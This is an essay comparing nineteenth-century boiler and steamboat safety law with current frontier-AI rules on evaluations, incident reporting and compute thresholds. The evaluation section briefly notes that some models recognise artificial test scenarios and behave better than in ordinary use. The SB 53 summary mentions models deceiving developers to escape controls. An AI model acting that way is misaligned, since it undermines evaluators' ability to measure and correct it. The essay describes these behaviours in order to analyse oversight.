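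An engineer could have helped the jury, but nobody had settled who should pay him. An act of 1836 provided for paying doctors who testified, but nothing similar existed for engineers. In 1869 jurors in Oxford wanted a scientific investigation of a fatal explosion at Sutton Courtenay, and the coroner told them he had no authority to pay for one. The next year the Portsmouth coroner asked the Home Office for an engineer and got one from the Board of Trade, the department that dealt with shipping and railways. A few months later the Barnstaple coroner made a similar request, but the Home Office refused to recommend payment. The Home Office and the Board of Trade had each spent much of the 1860s arguing that boilers were the other's responsibility.

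A boiler explosion at Batley in Yorkshire shows what coroners' juries could miss. It killed 16 people, and the jury called it an accident. Hugh Mason told the House of Commons in February 1882 (Hansard) that, according to the evidence, the owner had bought the boiler second-hand, used it for 25 years and put a large stone on the safety valve to raise the pressure. After Members of Parliament complained, the Home Secretary ordered a scientific inquiry, and a court later convicted the owner of manslaughter. Mason, president of a Manchester association that inspected its members' boilers, said its investigations had shown that explosions were not mysterious, because no boiler burst without ample warning.

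### The inquiries of 1882

Mason was speaking for a bill that became law that July. The *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* (Irish Statute Book) required the owner or user of a boiler that exploded to notify the Board of Trade within 24 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt, or risk a fine of up to £20. The form had questions about which part had failed, the boiler's working pressure, and who had last inspected or insured it. With enough completed forms, an engineer could look for patterns that no single inquest would reveal.

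The Board could then send an independent engineer to make a preliminary inquiry. If it wanted a fuller investigation, it could set up a court of at least two commissioners, including a practical boiler engineer and a lawyer. These investigators could enter buildings, summon witnesses, demand documents and take evidence under oath. The Board decided whether to hold an inquiry, but if it held one, it had to publish the report. A court also had to state the causes of the explosion.

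The act did not cover household boilers, government boilers, or boilers in mines and on certified steamships. Parliament extended it to mines and British ships with the *Boiler Explosions Act, 1890*. Bartrip writes that this law also covered household and government boilers, but its text in the Irish Statute Book exempts both.

Joseph Chamberlain, president of the Board of Trade, drew on his experience with railway accidents and shipwrecks in supporting the bill. He told the Commons that knowing the causes of accidents was at least halfway to preventing them. Another member, Mr Mac Iver, objected that there were already inquiries and that the country needed inspection. The act did not require anyone to inspect a boiler or prove he could run one.

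The early figures support Mac Iver. Bartrip reprints yearly counts that total 111 explosions in 1880–82 and 117 in 1883–85. Deaths fell from 148 to 88, but 71 of the earlier deaths came in 1880 alone. The new duty to report may have revealed small explosions that earlier counts missed, so the comparison could hide some improvement. But it does not show that inquiries alone made explosions rarer in those years. Deaths had also been falling since about 1870, well before the act, while boiler use grew. Bartrip gives several possible reasons, including private inspection and the change from wrought iron to stronger mild steel.

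The inquiries might have achieved more if someone had drawn general lessons from them. The Board published annual reports from 1884, but Bartrip finds them mostly descriptive, with few generalisations and few proposals for reform. Parliament had not agreed on the main cause of explosions. According to Hansard, Lord Derby told the House of Lords that nearly all of 1,000 explosions had come from bad boilers. In the Commons, Captain Aylmer blamed the men in charge, and trade unions also emphasised misuse. The cause people blamed affected whether they had reason to want boilers inspected or attendants examined. Counting explosions could not settle the dispute, because a worn boiler run by an untrained attendant fits both explanations.

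### How far researchers can explain an AI model

Like boilermakers in 1830, frontier developers can build machines that work without being able to explain all their failures. They train a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, a little at a time, until its output improves on the training examples and tasks. Nobody writes the rules the finished model follows. Its developer can read every number and still be unable to explain why the model gave one user a dangerous answer and refused another.

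Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside an AI model do. They look for patterns of activity that appear when the model processes a particular idea, such as a city or a false statement. Then they strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes. Like injecting water into hot steam, this test can show that a supposed cause is wrong. Researchers have explained some individual behaviours this way, but they cannot yet examine the inside of a new frontier model and list the situations in which it will do harm.

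Developers therefore depend heavily on evaluations, which measure behaviour without explaining it. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 test tasks and never does the harmful thing that the testers are looking for. If the chance of harm on each task is *p*, and the tasks are independent of one another, the chance of a completely clean result is

(1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>

This stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 0.003. A model with a clean result could therefore still cause harm in nearly 3 of every 1,000 tasks, or close to 3,000 times in a million uses. More tests would narrow the range, but the calculation assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the tasks the model will be given in use.

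That assumption is often the weak point. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders can rarely tell from public information about a frontier model whether an evaluation's conclusions generalise, or even what the exact test conditions were. They want auditors to check that an evaluation measures what it is supposed to and that its conditions resemble real use. An evaluation of hacking skill, for example, could fail the first check if the answers were in the model's training data, and the second if real attackers had better tools than the testers.

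A sound result can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust their models and the software around them, and users find new uses for them. They add that risk comes from the combination of software, hardware and the company's decisions, which a test of the model alone can miss. A hydrostatic test likewise could not reveal a feed pump that stopped at every landing.

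Some models can detect signs that a situation is artificial, and they may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Boilers offer no parallel to this. A dishonest steamboat engineer could take the extra weight off the safety valve before an inspection, but the thickness of the iron shell stayed the same. If a model's behaviour depends on whether it is in a test, repeating the same test a thousand times gives little information about its behaviour elsewhere. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. Interpretability may also help, because researchers can suppress the internal signs that a model has recognised a test and see whether its behaviour gets worse, though they have to find the right signs first.

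Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. They judge that the top two, at which auditors take much less on trust, are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Even the top level would mainly give confidence that the company had not seriously deceived the auditors, and would not by itself provide a theory of why models fail.

### What developers have to report

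Lawmakers have begun to require reports of serious AI failures. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must document serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The act also gives the European Commission power to demand documents and evaluate models itself. It does not require each incident report to be published.

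California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers certain injuries and deaths, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The law exempts individual reports from public-records requests and calls for anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

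The British act of 1882 was broader in that it covered every explosion of a boiler within its scope, including those that hurt nobody. Such near misses show what can go wrong before it kills anyone. The act was also more open, because an independent engineer's report on a burst boiler had to be public. An owner in Leeds could therefore learn from a failure in Glasgow. Anonymised summaries may show how often a fault occurs, but another AI developer would usually need technical detail to check its own models for it.

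AI investigators have one large advantage over the engineers who examined exploded boilers, because they can rerun the situation that led to a failure. If the developer has kept the model and a record of its inputs, this can be done thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. An outside investigator would need access to both, which the developer holds. Brundage and colleagues recommend a fresh review of a company after any serious incident, with access to non-public material. Without such access, outsiders must rely on the developer's account and may be little better informed than a coroner's jury.

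### Regulating before the causes are fully known

Governments regulated boilers before the science of steam was complete. France had boiler rules before the Franklin Institute existed, and Safety in Engineering notes that people were building high-pressure boilers before they understood them well. The explosion rate on the western rivers was also falling well before most rivermen had heard of the Institute's findings. In a modern example from Mashaw, companies spend billions of dollars on clinical trials because nobody understands biochemistry well enough to predict how a new drug will affect people.

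These cases show that a full explanation is not necessary, because a good test can partly replace one. An inspector who pumps cold water into a boiler until it leaks does not need to know whether rust, poor iron or a bad rivet has weakened it. The test works because the water pushes on the plates much as steam does, and because the boiler will be nearly the same next week. A clinical trial works for similar reasons, since its patients resemble at least some of the people who will later take the drug.

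Evaluations of frontier models meet these conditions less well. Models are used in far more varied situations than the tests cover, the system may change soon after testing, and the model may react to being tested. Evaluations can still reveal dangers. If a model breaks into a computer network during a test, the testers have learned that it can, whatever the reason. If it doesn't, they have learned much less, because it might succeed with different instructions or behave differently elsewhere.

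The history of steam therefore supports requiring evaluations and incident reports now, while the science is incomplete. It gives less support to a rule that treats a passed evaluation as proof of safety. An inspector could more reasonably treat a boiler as safe after it had withstood pressure well above its working level. Testers can so far only partly predict how the most capable models will fail, and they are better at predicting dangers they have already seen than those they have not thought to look for.

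## Rules precise enough to inspect against

Someone has to turn knowledge of why boilers burst into a rule that an inspector can apply, which means deciding how strong a boiler must be before it may carry passengers. A rule is inspectable if two competent inspectors who examine the same machine separately reach the same answer. A minimum plate thickness meets this test because both inspectors can measure the iron, but a duty to keep the boiler safe does not, because one inspector may pass an old boiler that the other would scrap.

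Inspectable rules also let an owner find out before buying a boiler whether it will pass, and let a supervisor check an inspector's work by repeating the measurement. But Congress wrote several rules that were easy to check and still did harm.

### What Congress asked inspectors to check

In 1838 Congress required boiler inspectors to certify a boiler's age and give their opinion on whether it was "sound and fit for use." The law specified no plate thickness, test or maximum pressure. If one inspector passed a boiler and another refused it, nobody could show from the law that either was wrong.

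Congress left boilers and hulls to opinion, but other parts of the same act were quite exact. A steamer of up to 200 tons on the larger lakes or at sea had to carry two boats, each able to hold at least 20 people, and a bigger steamer had to carry three. These numbers are in the statute, although *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a *Washington University Law Review* note on what AI law can learn from older industries, describes the lifeboat rule as no more specific than the rest of the act.

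The Act of 1852 had much more to say about boilers.

| Matter | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Plates | No rule | Wrought iron with the maker's stamp, at least a quarter of an inch thick for a 42-inch high-pressure boiler and in proportion for other sizes |
| Working pressure | No rule | At most 110 pounds per square inch for a new boiler of that size |
| Test | Whatever the inspector chose | Hydrostatic test before first use and every year |
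| Water level | No rule | Pumps able to keep the water four inches above the flues, whether or not the boat was moving |
| Safety valves | Crew to open the valve at every stop | Enough valves of suitable size, one of which inspectors could put out of the crew's reach |
| Gauges | No rule | Gauge-cocks, a water gauge and a steam gauge |
| Last resort | No rule | Fusible alloy on the flues of high-pressure boilers |

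Congress made the 42-inch boiler the standard, and inspectors rated all other boilers by comparing their strength with it. An old boiler of the same width with plates three-sixteenths of an inch thick was three-quarters as strong, so its pressure limit was 82.5 pounds. Congress also ordered the Treasury to supply uniform testing instruments so that inspectors in different ports would get the same results.

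Much of the act still depended on judgment. Valves had to be of "suitable dimensions," for example, and the hull had to suit the boat's trade. Inspectors could depart from the pressure rules for an existing boiler if they thought the rules would be unjust to its owner and an exception would be safe. But they had to write their reason on the certificate, and the captain had to display a copy on board.

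### How severe the pressure test was

The act set different hydrostatic test ratios for high-pressure and low-pressure boilers. For high-pressure boilers, Congress fixed the ratio of test pressure to working pressure at 165 to 110, or 1.5. Nearly all the western boats came under this rule. Low-pressure boilers could work at three-quarters of the test pressure, so one that passed at 20 pounds could work at 15, a ratio of only 1.33. Accounts of the act give both figures, and Mashaw uses the 1.5 ratio in one place and the three-quarters rule in another.

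At its working pressure, the standard boiler carried a stress of 9,240 pounds per square inch (110 × 21 ÷ 0.25). Its breaking point depended on the seams, which were weaker than the solid plate because rivet holes remove metal. In experiments that the British engineer William Fairbairn reported to the Royal Society in 1850, a seam with one row of rivets had about 56 percent of the plate's strength, and a seam with two rows had about 70 percent. Good plate broke at roughly 50,000 pounds per square inch, so a seam with one row would fail at about 28,000.

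| Pressure in the standard boiler | Stress in the plate | Share of a single-riveted seam's strength |
|---|---|---|
| 110 pounds (working pressure) | 9,240 | 33 percent |
| 165 pounds (test under the Act of 1852) | 13,860 | 50 percent |
| 330 pounds (test in the Franklin Institute's draft law) | 27,720 | 99 percent |

A sound new boiler would therefore pass the 1852 test easily, and a worn one would fail only after losing about half its strength. If rust had thinned the plates by about a third, from 0.25 to 0.17 inches, the boiler would probably still pass, because the stress in the test would be 165 × 21 ÷ 0.17, or about 20,400 pounds per square inch.

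The Institute's test, at three times the working pressure, would have caught that boiler and many others. It would also have brought a new boiler of the standard design to the edge of bursting. Wrought iron starts to stretch permanently at somewhat more than half its breaking strength, so even a boiler that survived might have been left with strained seams. Owners would have needed thicker plates or lower pressures, which may have been the intention, since the draft set its own minimum thickness. With half-inch plates, a test at 330 pounds puts no more stress on the iron than the 1852 test put on quarter-inch plates.

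The 1852 test protected passengers only if crews kept to the working pressure, and they often did not. Bernhardt reports that in 1859 the supervising inspector at St. Louis barred an engineer, Robert Hood, from the *City of Memphis* for carrying too much pressure. A boiler that would burst at 180 pounds could pass the test in the morning and explode that afternoon if its engineer let the pressure climb that high. A new boiler would hold to about 330 pounds, so most boats could exceed the limit without an explosion. The yearly test could still have saved lives by removing the weakest boilers, even though it did not prove the others safe at the pressures their crews used.

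### Exact rules that did harm

In 1838 Congress required steamboats to use iron rods or chains instead of hemp ropes to connect the steering wheel to the rudder. Ropes could burn through in a fire, leaving the pilot unable to steer for the shore. Anyone could check compliance by looking at the steering gear, and violations carried a $300 penalty. But boats with chains were so hard to manoeuvre that Congress repealed the rule in 1843. Congress also let courts drop cases against owners who had honestly believed that the chains were unsafe.

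The rule about opening the safety valve at every stop was just as easy to check, but obeying it could leave the boiler short of water. Steam that escaped through the valve was water lost from the boiler, and on boats without a doctor pump, the feed pump stopped whenever the boat did. At a long stop, a crew that obeyed the rule lowered the water towards the flues and had no way to replace it. Edmund Burke also warned that opening the valve might set off an explosion, but that was doubtful science.

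France went furthest in writing exact rules. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, traces them to 1823, when the country had only about 200 steam engines. The Minister of the Interior had heard of explosions abroad and banned high-pressure engines near homes. Industrialists protested, and the government asked the Academy of Sciences for a compromise. Its commission, which included the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, proposed fusible plates and a safety valve that workers could not reach. In 1828 an official circular added a formula for the thickness of the boiler:

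thickness = 0.018 × diameter × (pressure − 1) + 3

The formula gives the thickness in millimetres from the diameter in centimetres and the pressure in atmospheres. For the American standard boiler, 107 centimetres across and working at about 8.5 atmospheres, the result is 17.4 millimetres, almost three times the quarter-inch that Congress accepted in 1852. The extra metal allowed for wear, because the French mining engineers who enforced the rules inspected each boiler only once a year and only from the outside.

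Fressoz argues that the standard both reduced the danger and made it legitimate. It replaced a ban and so allowed high-pressure boilers into cities. An 1830 engineering manual criticized the legal protection given to owners who complied, because most accidents came from poor maintenance, which the formula did not cover. An industrial society in Mulhouse refused to lock up the second safety valve as the rules required, because nobody could then check whether the valve had stuck.

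The thick plates required in France did not make its boilers noticeably safer than British ones. In the 1860s about 6 boilers in every 10,000 exploded each year in each country, though Britain had no thickness rule for boilers on land. The comparison is rough, since nobody counted British boilers officially and private engineers were already inspecting some of them. The French rules may still have prevented the worst boilers from being built. Fressoz does not find that they held back invention. Because the required thickness grew with the diameter, they favoured designs that heated the water in narrow tubes, and the French engineer Julien Belleville sold such boilers to navies abroad. The government dropped the thickness formula in 1865 under pressure from industry.

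### The Evans safety guard

The Act of 1852 had a precise rule that nobody could reliably meet. The alloy on the outer boilers had to melt at the highest pressure allowed, and the alloy on the inner boilers at ten pounds more. Steam at 120 pounds is only about six degrees Fahrenheit hotter than steam at 110, so the two alloys' melting points had to be that close. James Booth, the chemist at the Philadelphia Mint who made the alloy for the Treasury, reported that most melting points could not be fixed "within many degrees."

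In April 1854 the supervising inspectors tried to make the rule work by banning any fitting that exposed the alloy to steam pressure, which the Franklin Institute had found could spoil it. In practice this favoured Cadwallader Evans's device, the Evans Patent Safety Guard, which held the alloy away from the pressure and let steam escape as a warning when the alloy melted. Davis Embree, the supervising inspector at St. Louis, voted against the ban because he thought it would create a monopoly.

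Hundreds of steamboats had the guard by 1855, and Bernhardt writes that their engineers hated it. They called it "humbug" and complained that it went off far below the pressure on the boat's certificate. Some wired it down so it could not go off.

Embree's successor, Charles Ross, argued in 1859 that every high-pressure passenger boiler to explode in the West in the previous four years had carried a guard, and that none of the guards had given the alarm. This is limited evidence against the guards, because if nearly all boats carried them, nearly all the boats that exploded would have too, even if the guards had prevented many other explosions. The guards sometimes did go off when they should. After the *Princess* exploded in February 1859, a grand jury found that one of her engineers had twice let the guards blow off steam, a sign of low water. But the guards often went off for no reason,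 which taught engineers to ignore them, and an inspector who saw a guard in place could not tell whether the crew would wire it down after he left.

### Correcting the rules

The supervising inspectors, whom Congress had empowered to make rules for the local inspectors, started making them before most of the act took effect. One early rule dealt with an ambiguity about how a boiler's size affected its permitted pressure. Congress had told inspectors to rate narrower boilers by their strength, which would allow about 128 pounds in a 36-inch boiler with quarter-inch plates. But it had also capped the hydrostatic test at 165 pounds, which implied a limit of 110 for every boiler. In August 1853 the board specified in more detail how the permitted pressure depended on the diameter.

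The board also dealt with dangers that Congress had not thought of. Mashaw lists rules that required spark arresters on wood-burning boats and prohibited life preservers that were inflatable or stuffed with cork dust. Inventors constantly sent the board new devices, and it advised inspectors on which ones worked. When it approved a device, it made clear that others that worked equally well were also acceptable. Such a rule specifies a result and leaves the design open, so it is less likely to go out of date.

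The board could not remove a bad rule from the statute. Benjamin Crawford, the supervising inspector at Pittsburgh, tried to remove the alloy requirement in 1858, and Ross expected the board to abolish the guards the next year. Treasury Secretary Howell Cobb replied that the inspectors had "no power to repeal any provisions of the Act." They could adopt something better than the Evans guard, or report that the alloy was useless and leave the matter to Congress.

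The board drafted a bill of 28 sections in 1856 and held meetings with congressional committees to explain it, but by 1860 Congress had enacted none of its proposals. The law did not allow plugs of pure tin instead of alloy until 1871. Tin melts at a predictable temperature, about 450 degrees, but this is roughly 100 degrees hotter than the steam in a boiler at its legal limit. A tin plug could therefore warn of low water but could no longer enforce a pressure limit. The alloy rule had lasted nearly nineteen years, compared with five for the rudder-chain rule, even though an expert board had wanted to change the alloy rule for more than half of that time.

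### A common code for land boilers

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers in American factories and sawmills. According to Fressoz, American boilers exploded about four times as often as British or French ones in 1882–92. He blames some of the difference on cheap machinery in remote sawmills, so it can't be attributed to missing rules alone.

Massachusetts wrote the first full set of state boiler rules after a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton in 1905. In 1907 its legislature created a Board of Boiler Rules, whose members came from boiler manufacturers, users and insurers and from the engineers who ran the boilers. Ohio followed in 1911. Other states and cities were writing their own rules, so a boiler built for one state could be illegal in the next. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers appointed a committee to draft a common code, and the society adopted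 the code in 1914.

The code calculated the permitted pressure from the strength of the metal, as inspectors had done since 1852, but it included the seams and a fixed margin of safety:

pressure = (strength of plate × thickness × seam efficiency) ÷ (radius × 5)

Seam efficiency is the strength of the seam as a share of the strength of the plate, and the 5 is the margin. With Fairbairn's figures for single-riveted iron, the steamboat standard of 1852 comes out at

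(50,000 × 0.25 × 0.56) ÷ (21 × 5) ≈ 67 pounds

Congress had allowed 110. Two inspectors with the same measurements would get the same answer from the formula, which works for any size of boiler and any metal of known strength.

The society could not enforce the code. States made it binding by adopting it as law, and the society's committee kept answering questions about its meaning and revising it. This arrangement avoided the trouble the steamboat board had with Congress, because the engineers who understood the code could also change it. The arrangement gave manufacturers a large say in their own regulation, but users and insurers had reasons to resist weak rules, since they paid when a boiler burst.

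### What the law requires of AI developers

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws specifically about frontier models. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no comparable law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

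| Law | Models and companies covered | Requirements an outsider can check | Requirements that depend on judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and others the Commission designates | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold; keep technical documents | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce "systemic risks"; keep it secure |
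| SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report incidents within 15 days | Follow the framework |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Follow the framework |

The measurable requirements in AI law concern size, paperwork and deadlines. None limits the model itself the way the 1852 law limited boiler pressure to 110 pounds per square inch. No law bars a company from releasing a model whose measured skill at hacking or designing a virus exceeds a set level.

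The laws rely on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it will apply and how it protects the model from theft. It must then follow this framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to meet the AI Act's requirements. Companies that sign its safety chapter also write a framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release.

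This is a little like letting every steamboat owner choose his own maximum pressure and fining him if he exceeds it. There are good reasons for it. Developers know the most about their models, and a legislature that wrote detailed limits today might repeat the mistake of the fusible alloy. A published promise that the state can enforce is also better than a voluntary one. But a developer with a vague or lax framework faces less legal risk than one with a strict framework. SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

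How a company words a commitment affects whether an inspector can check that the company has kept it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes frameworks in which developers name in advance the model abilities that would be intolerable without safeguards. One example is helping people with only basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, a developer can ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

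Suppose 10 out of 100 novices succeed at a task without the model and 25 out of 100 succeed with it. Two evaluators could agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the framework's threshold. To make the rule inspectable, the framework would have to specify how large an increase counts, as well as the task, the time allowed and the novices' training. An evaluator who gave the novices a weekend might get a very different result from one who gave them a month.

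AI also lacks a unit like the pound per square inch. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. A ten-point rise on a benchmark may be a small improvement at one end of the scale and a huge one at the other. Rules can still limit particular abilities, since a pass mark on a fixed test requires only that evaluators can repeat the test. A margin of safety is harder to set. An inspector could pump a boiler to 1.5 times its working pressure, but nobody knows how to test a model against 1.5 times the danger it will meet in use.

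### Computing power as a threshold

The amount of computation used in training comes closest to a physical measurement, which is why all three laws use it to decide which models to cover. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer can calculate this number before training starts, long before anyone can test what the model will do.

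Two people can still count a model's training computation differently, because SB 53 includes the original training and any later fine-tuning but does not mention computation used by another model to write the training material. Outsiders also have to rely on the developer's figures. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* reports that Claude 3.7, Anthropic's flagship model of early 2025, took just under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, but the figure came from a business professor who said he got it from the company's press team.

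Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the models it released that year had also fallen below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This is a serious problem for the California threshold, because a model below it is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, however capable it is, and its developer does not have to publish a report when releasing it. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold still needs a framework, but a company that kept every model below it would have no duties under the act. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

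The gap will grow as training methods improve. If these improvements cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A year after that, an equally capable model would fall below the EU's threshold as well.

Critics had predicted this during the debate over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that the cost of that much computation would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, at which point the bill would no longer have covered models trained with it. SB 53 avoids this problem by using the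 company's revenue instead of the cost of training.

The note also points out that a small model trained only on dangerous material could be a threat at a tiny fraction of the threshold. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or 0.3 percent of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold (the note gives 3 percent). Nathan Calvin, who advised on SB 1047, replied that no kind of regulation could reach such specialised models. His reply does not address general models like Claude 3.7, which come from large, well-known companies.

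An early version of SB 1047 would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Legislators removed that clause after technology companies objected. Performance was the right thing to target, but evaluators could keep disagreeing about whether two models performed equally well. Training computation is much easier to check, but it is becoming a worse guide to danger. Legislators could use computation better by covering companies according to their total computing power and applying the rules to all of those companies' most capable models. A leading developer also needs computing power to run experiments and serve its users, so this would probably identify the right companies even when their individual training runs are small.

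### Who can change the AI rules

The European Commission can raise or lower the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The code of practice can change without an amendment to the act. These powers are wider than those of the steamboat board, which could add to the statute but not remove anything from it. New York's act gives an office in the state's Department of Financial Services some power to make rules.

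California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, but the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold will stay in force until the legislature votes to change it. The department is in much the same position as the steamboat board was when it sent Congress its proposals in the 1850s. SB 1047 would have let a state agency adjust the computing threshold on its own from 2027. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* criticises that bill for leaving technical details to an agency, and compares it with the Act of 1838. The Act of 1852 is a closer match, because no agency existed in 1838 to fill in the details.

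## Who the inspector works for

Precise rules are of little use if the inspector has a reason not to apply them. Under the Act of 1838, a captain with a worn boiler could shop for a lenient inspector and pay him for the certificate. Congress wrote much of the Act of 1852 to end that arrangement.

People often call an inspector independent without saying in what way. Six questions make the idea easier to check, because a statute or a contract will usually answer them:

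- *Appointment*: who gives the inspector the job, and who can take it away?
- *Pay*: does the inspector's income depend on the people he inspects?
- *Choice*: who decides which inspector examines a particular machine?
- *Access*: what may the inspector look at, and whose permission does he need?
- *Power to stop*: what happens to the machine if he refuses to pass it?
- *Review*: who checks his decisions, including his approvals?

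An inspector can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, a salaried official with no right to go aboard is independent of the owner but can't inspect the boiler.

An inspector needs to be competent as well as independent. A judge with no ties to the steamboat trade might be unable to tell a sound boiler from a rusted one, and the boat's own engineer might know the boiler thoroughly but work for an owner who could dismiss him. Competence and independence conflict when people can learn about a machine only by building or running it. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, people who understood steamboats after 1838 had strong financial reasons to go into building them, so judges found few candidates for inspector who were both qualified and disinterested.

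### Five dollars an inspection

In 1838 Congress told federal district judges to appoint "skilled and competent" inspectors when owners or captains applied for them. Inspectors swore to be impartial and could have no interest in manufacturing steamboat machinery. This conflict-of-interest rule did not exclude a man who owned part of a steamboat.

A boat's owner needed a hull inspection every year and a boiler inspection every six months, and he paid the inspector $5 for each. An inspector who did all three inspections for a boat earned $15 a year from it. With 100 boats he would have earned $1,500, the salary Congress later gave a supervising inspector. The inspector was owed the fee whether or not he approved the boat, but an owner he turned down could hire a different inspector the next time.

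An owner who was refused a certificate could also apply to another inspector at once, and the act did not require inspectors to tell anyone about a refusal. The customs officer who issued the boat's licence needed to see only a favourable certificate, so a boat that four inspectors had rejected looked the same on paper as one that had passed the first time.

This would have been a problem even if most inspectors were strict. Suppose a boat called at five ports, and the inspector at each had a 20 percent chance of passing it despite a dangerous boiler. If their judgments were independent of one another, the chance that at least one would pass it was

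1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.67

The owner of a bad boat therefore had a two-in-three chance of getting a certificate, even though any single inspector would probably have refused him.

Mashaw summarises similar complaints that Edmund Burke heard from customs collectors and others. The judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the men who wanted to be inspectors. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and boilers, but the act let one person inspect both. Captains looked for the inspector who knew least about whatever was wrong with their boat, and inspectors competed for the fees. Burke's informants considered the system little more than a useless tax.

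The Senate Committee on Commerce had already complained in 1840 that inspections were too often "nominal and formal merely," as Mashaw quotes. A House committee later proposed a small change in *A Bill Supplementary to an act, approved July seventh*, which would have required inspections to take place in front of two "good and disinterested witnesses," normally chosen by the customs collector. Witnesses could have caught an inspector who never went aboard, but could have done much less about one who went aboard and was too lenient.

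### The remedies of 1852

Congress changed almost every part of this system at once. The customs collector, the district judge and the supervising inspector for the region now chose the local inspectors, and the Treasury Secretary had to approve their choice. The owner still applied for an inspection, but he no longer had many competing inspectors to choose from.

Local inspectors received a fixed salary, from $200 a year in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans. An inspector who took any other payment for his work lost his post and could go to prison for six months.

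The steamboat industry still paid for much of the service through fees. Owners paid $20 to $35 a year for each boat, depending on its size, and engineers and pilots paid five dollars for a first licence and one dollar for a renewal. For the 1,122 steamers and roughly 5,500 licences of 1856, the fees must have come to between $28,000 and $67,000. The act's salaries for nine supervisors and two inspectors in each of 25 districts add up to about $56,000, so the fees may have covered the entire payroll. But the money went to the Treasury, and an inspector earned the same whether he passed a boat or refused it.

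In 1853 the supervising inspectors reported that pay in some districts was too low to attract or keep competent people. Inspectors at several ports earned $300 and would have needed other work, quite possibly in the steamboat trade.

Each district had one inspector for hulls and another for boilers, and both had to have practical knowledge of their subject. This mainly addressed incompetence, but it also meant a captain could no longer have a boatbuilder approve his boiler.

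**Conflicts of interest.** An inspector could not examine a boat in which he or a business associate had an interest. An inspection that broke this rule was void, so the owner might lose his certificate, which gave him a reason to avoid inspectors with a conflict. An inspector could still own a steamboat as long as someone else inspected it.

**Owners and crew could not get around a refusal by going to another district.** If one district's inspectors ordered repairs, inspectors elsewhere could not cancel the order, and could change it only if the boat had deteriorated and needed more work. A pilot or engineer whom one board had rejected as unfit could not get a licence from another. Customs collectors, except in San Francisco, sent one another the names of rejected men and boats so the rule could be enforced. In the example of the five ports, an owner would now have a one-in-five chance of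 getting a certificate, instead of two in three.

Inspectors who refused a certificate had to sign a statement explaining why. Mashaw believes the act was the first federal law to require written reasons for an administrative decision. With the statement, an owner could repair the fault or dispute the reasons, and a supervisor could tell whether the inspectors had applied the act or refused because they disliked the owner.

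**Appeals.** An owner, pilot or engineer could ask the supervising inspector to examine the case afresh. Only people the inspectors had ruled against could appeal, so a passenger who thought they had approved a dangerous boat could not. Supervisors could still discover lax approvals when they visited boats and local boards. They had to report a negligent board to the Treasury Secretary, who could dismiss its members. An inspector who deliberately signed a false certificate faced a fine of up to $500 or six months in prison.

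A passenger steamer could not get its papers without a certificate. If it ran anyway, the owner owed $500 and the government could seize the boat. Inspectors could also revoke the licence of a negligent engineer or pilot, taking away his livelihood without a trial.

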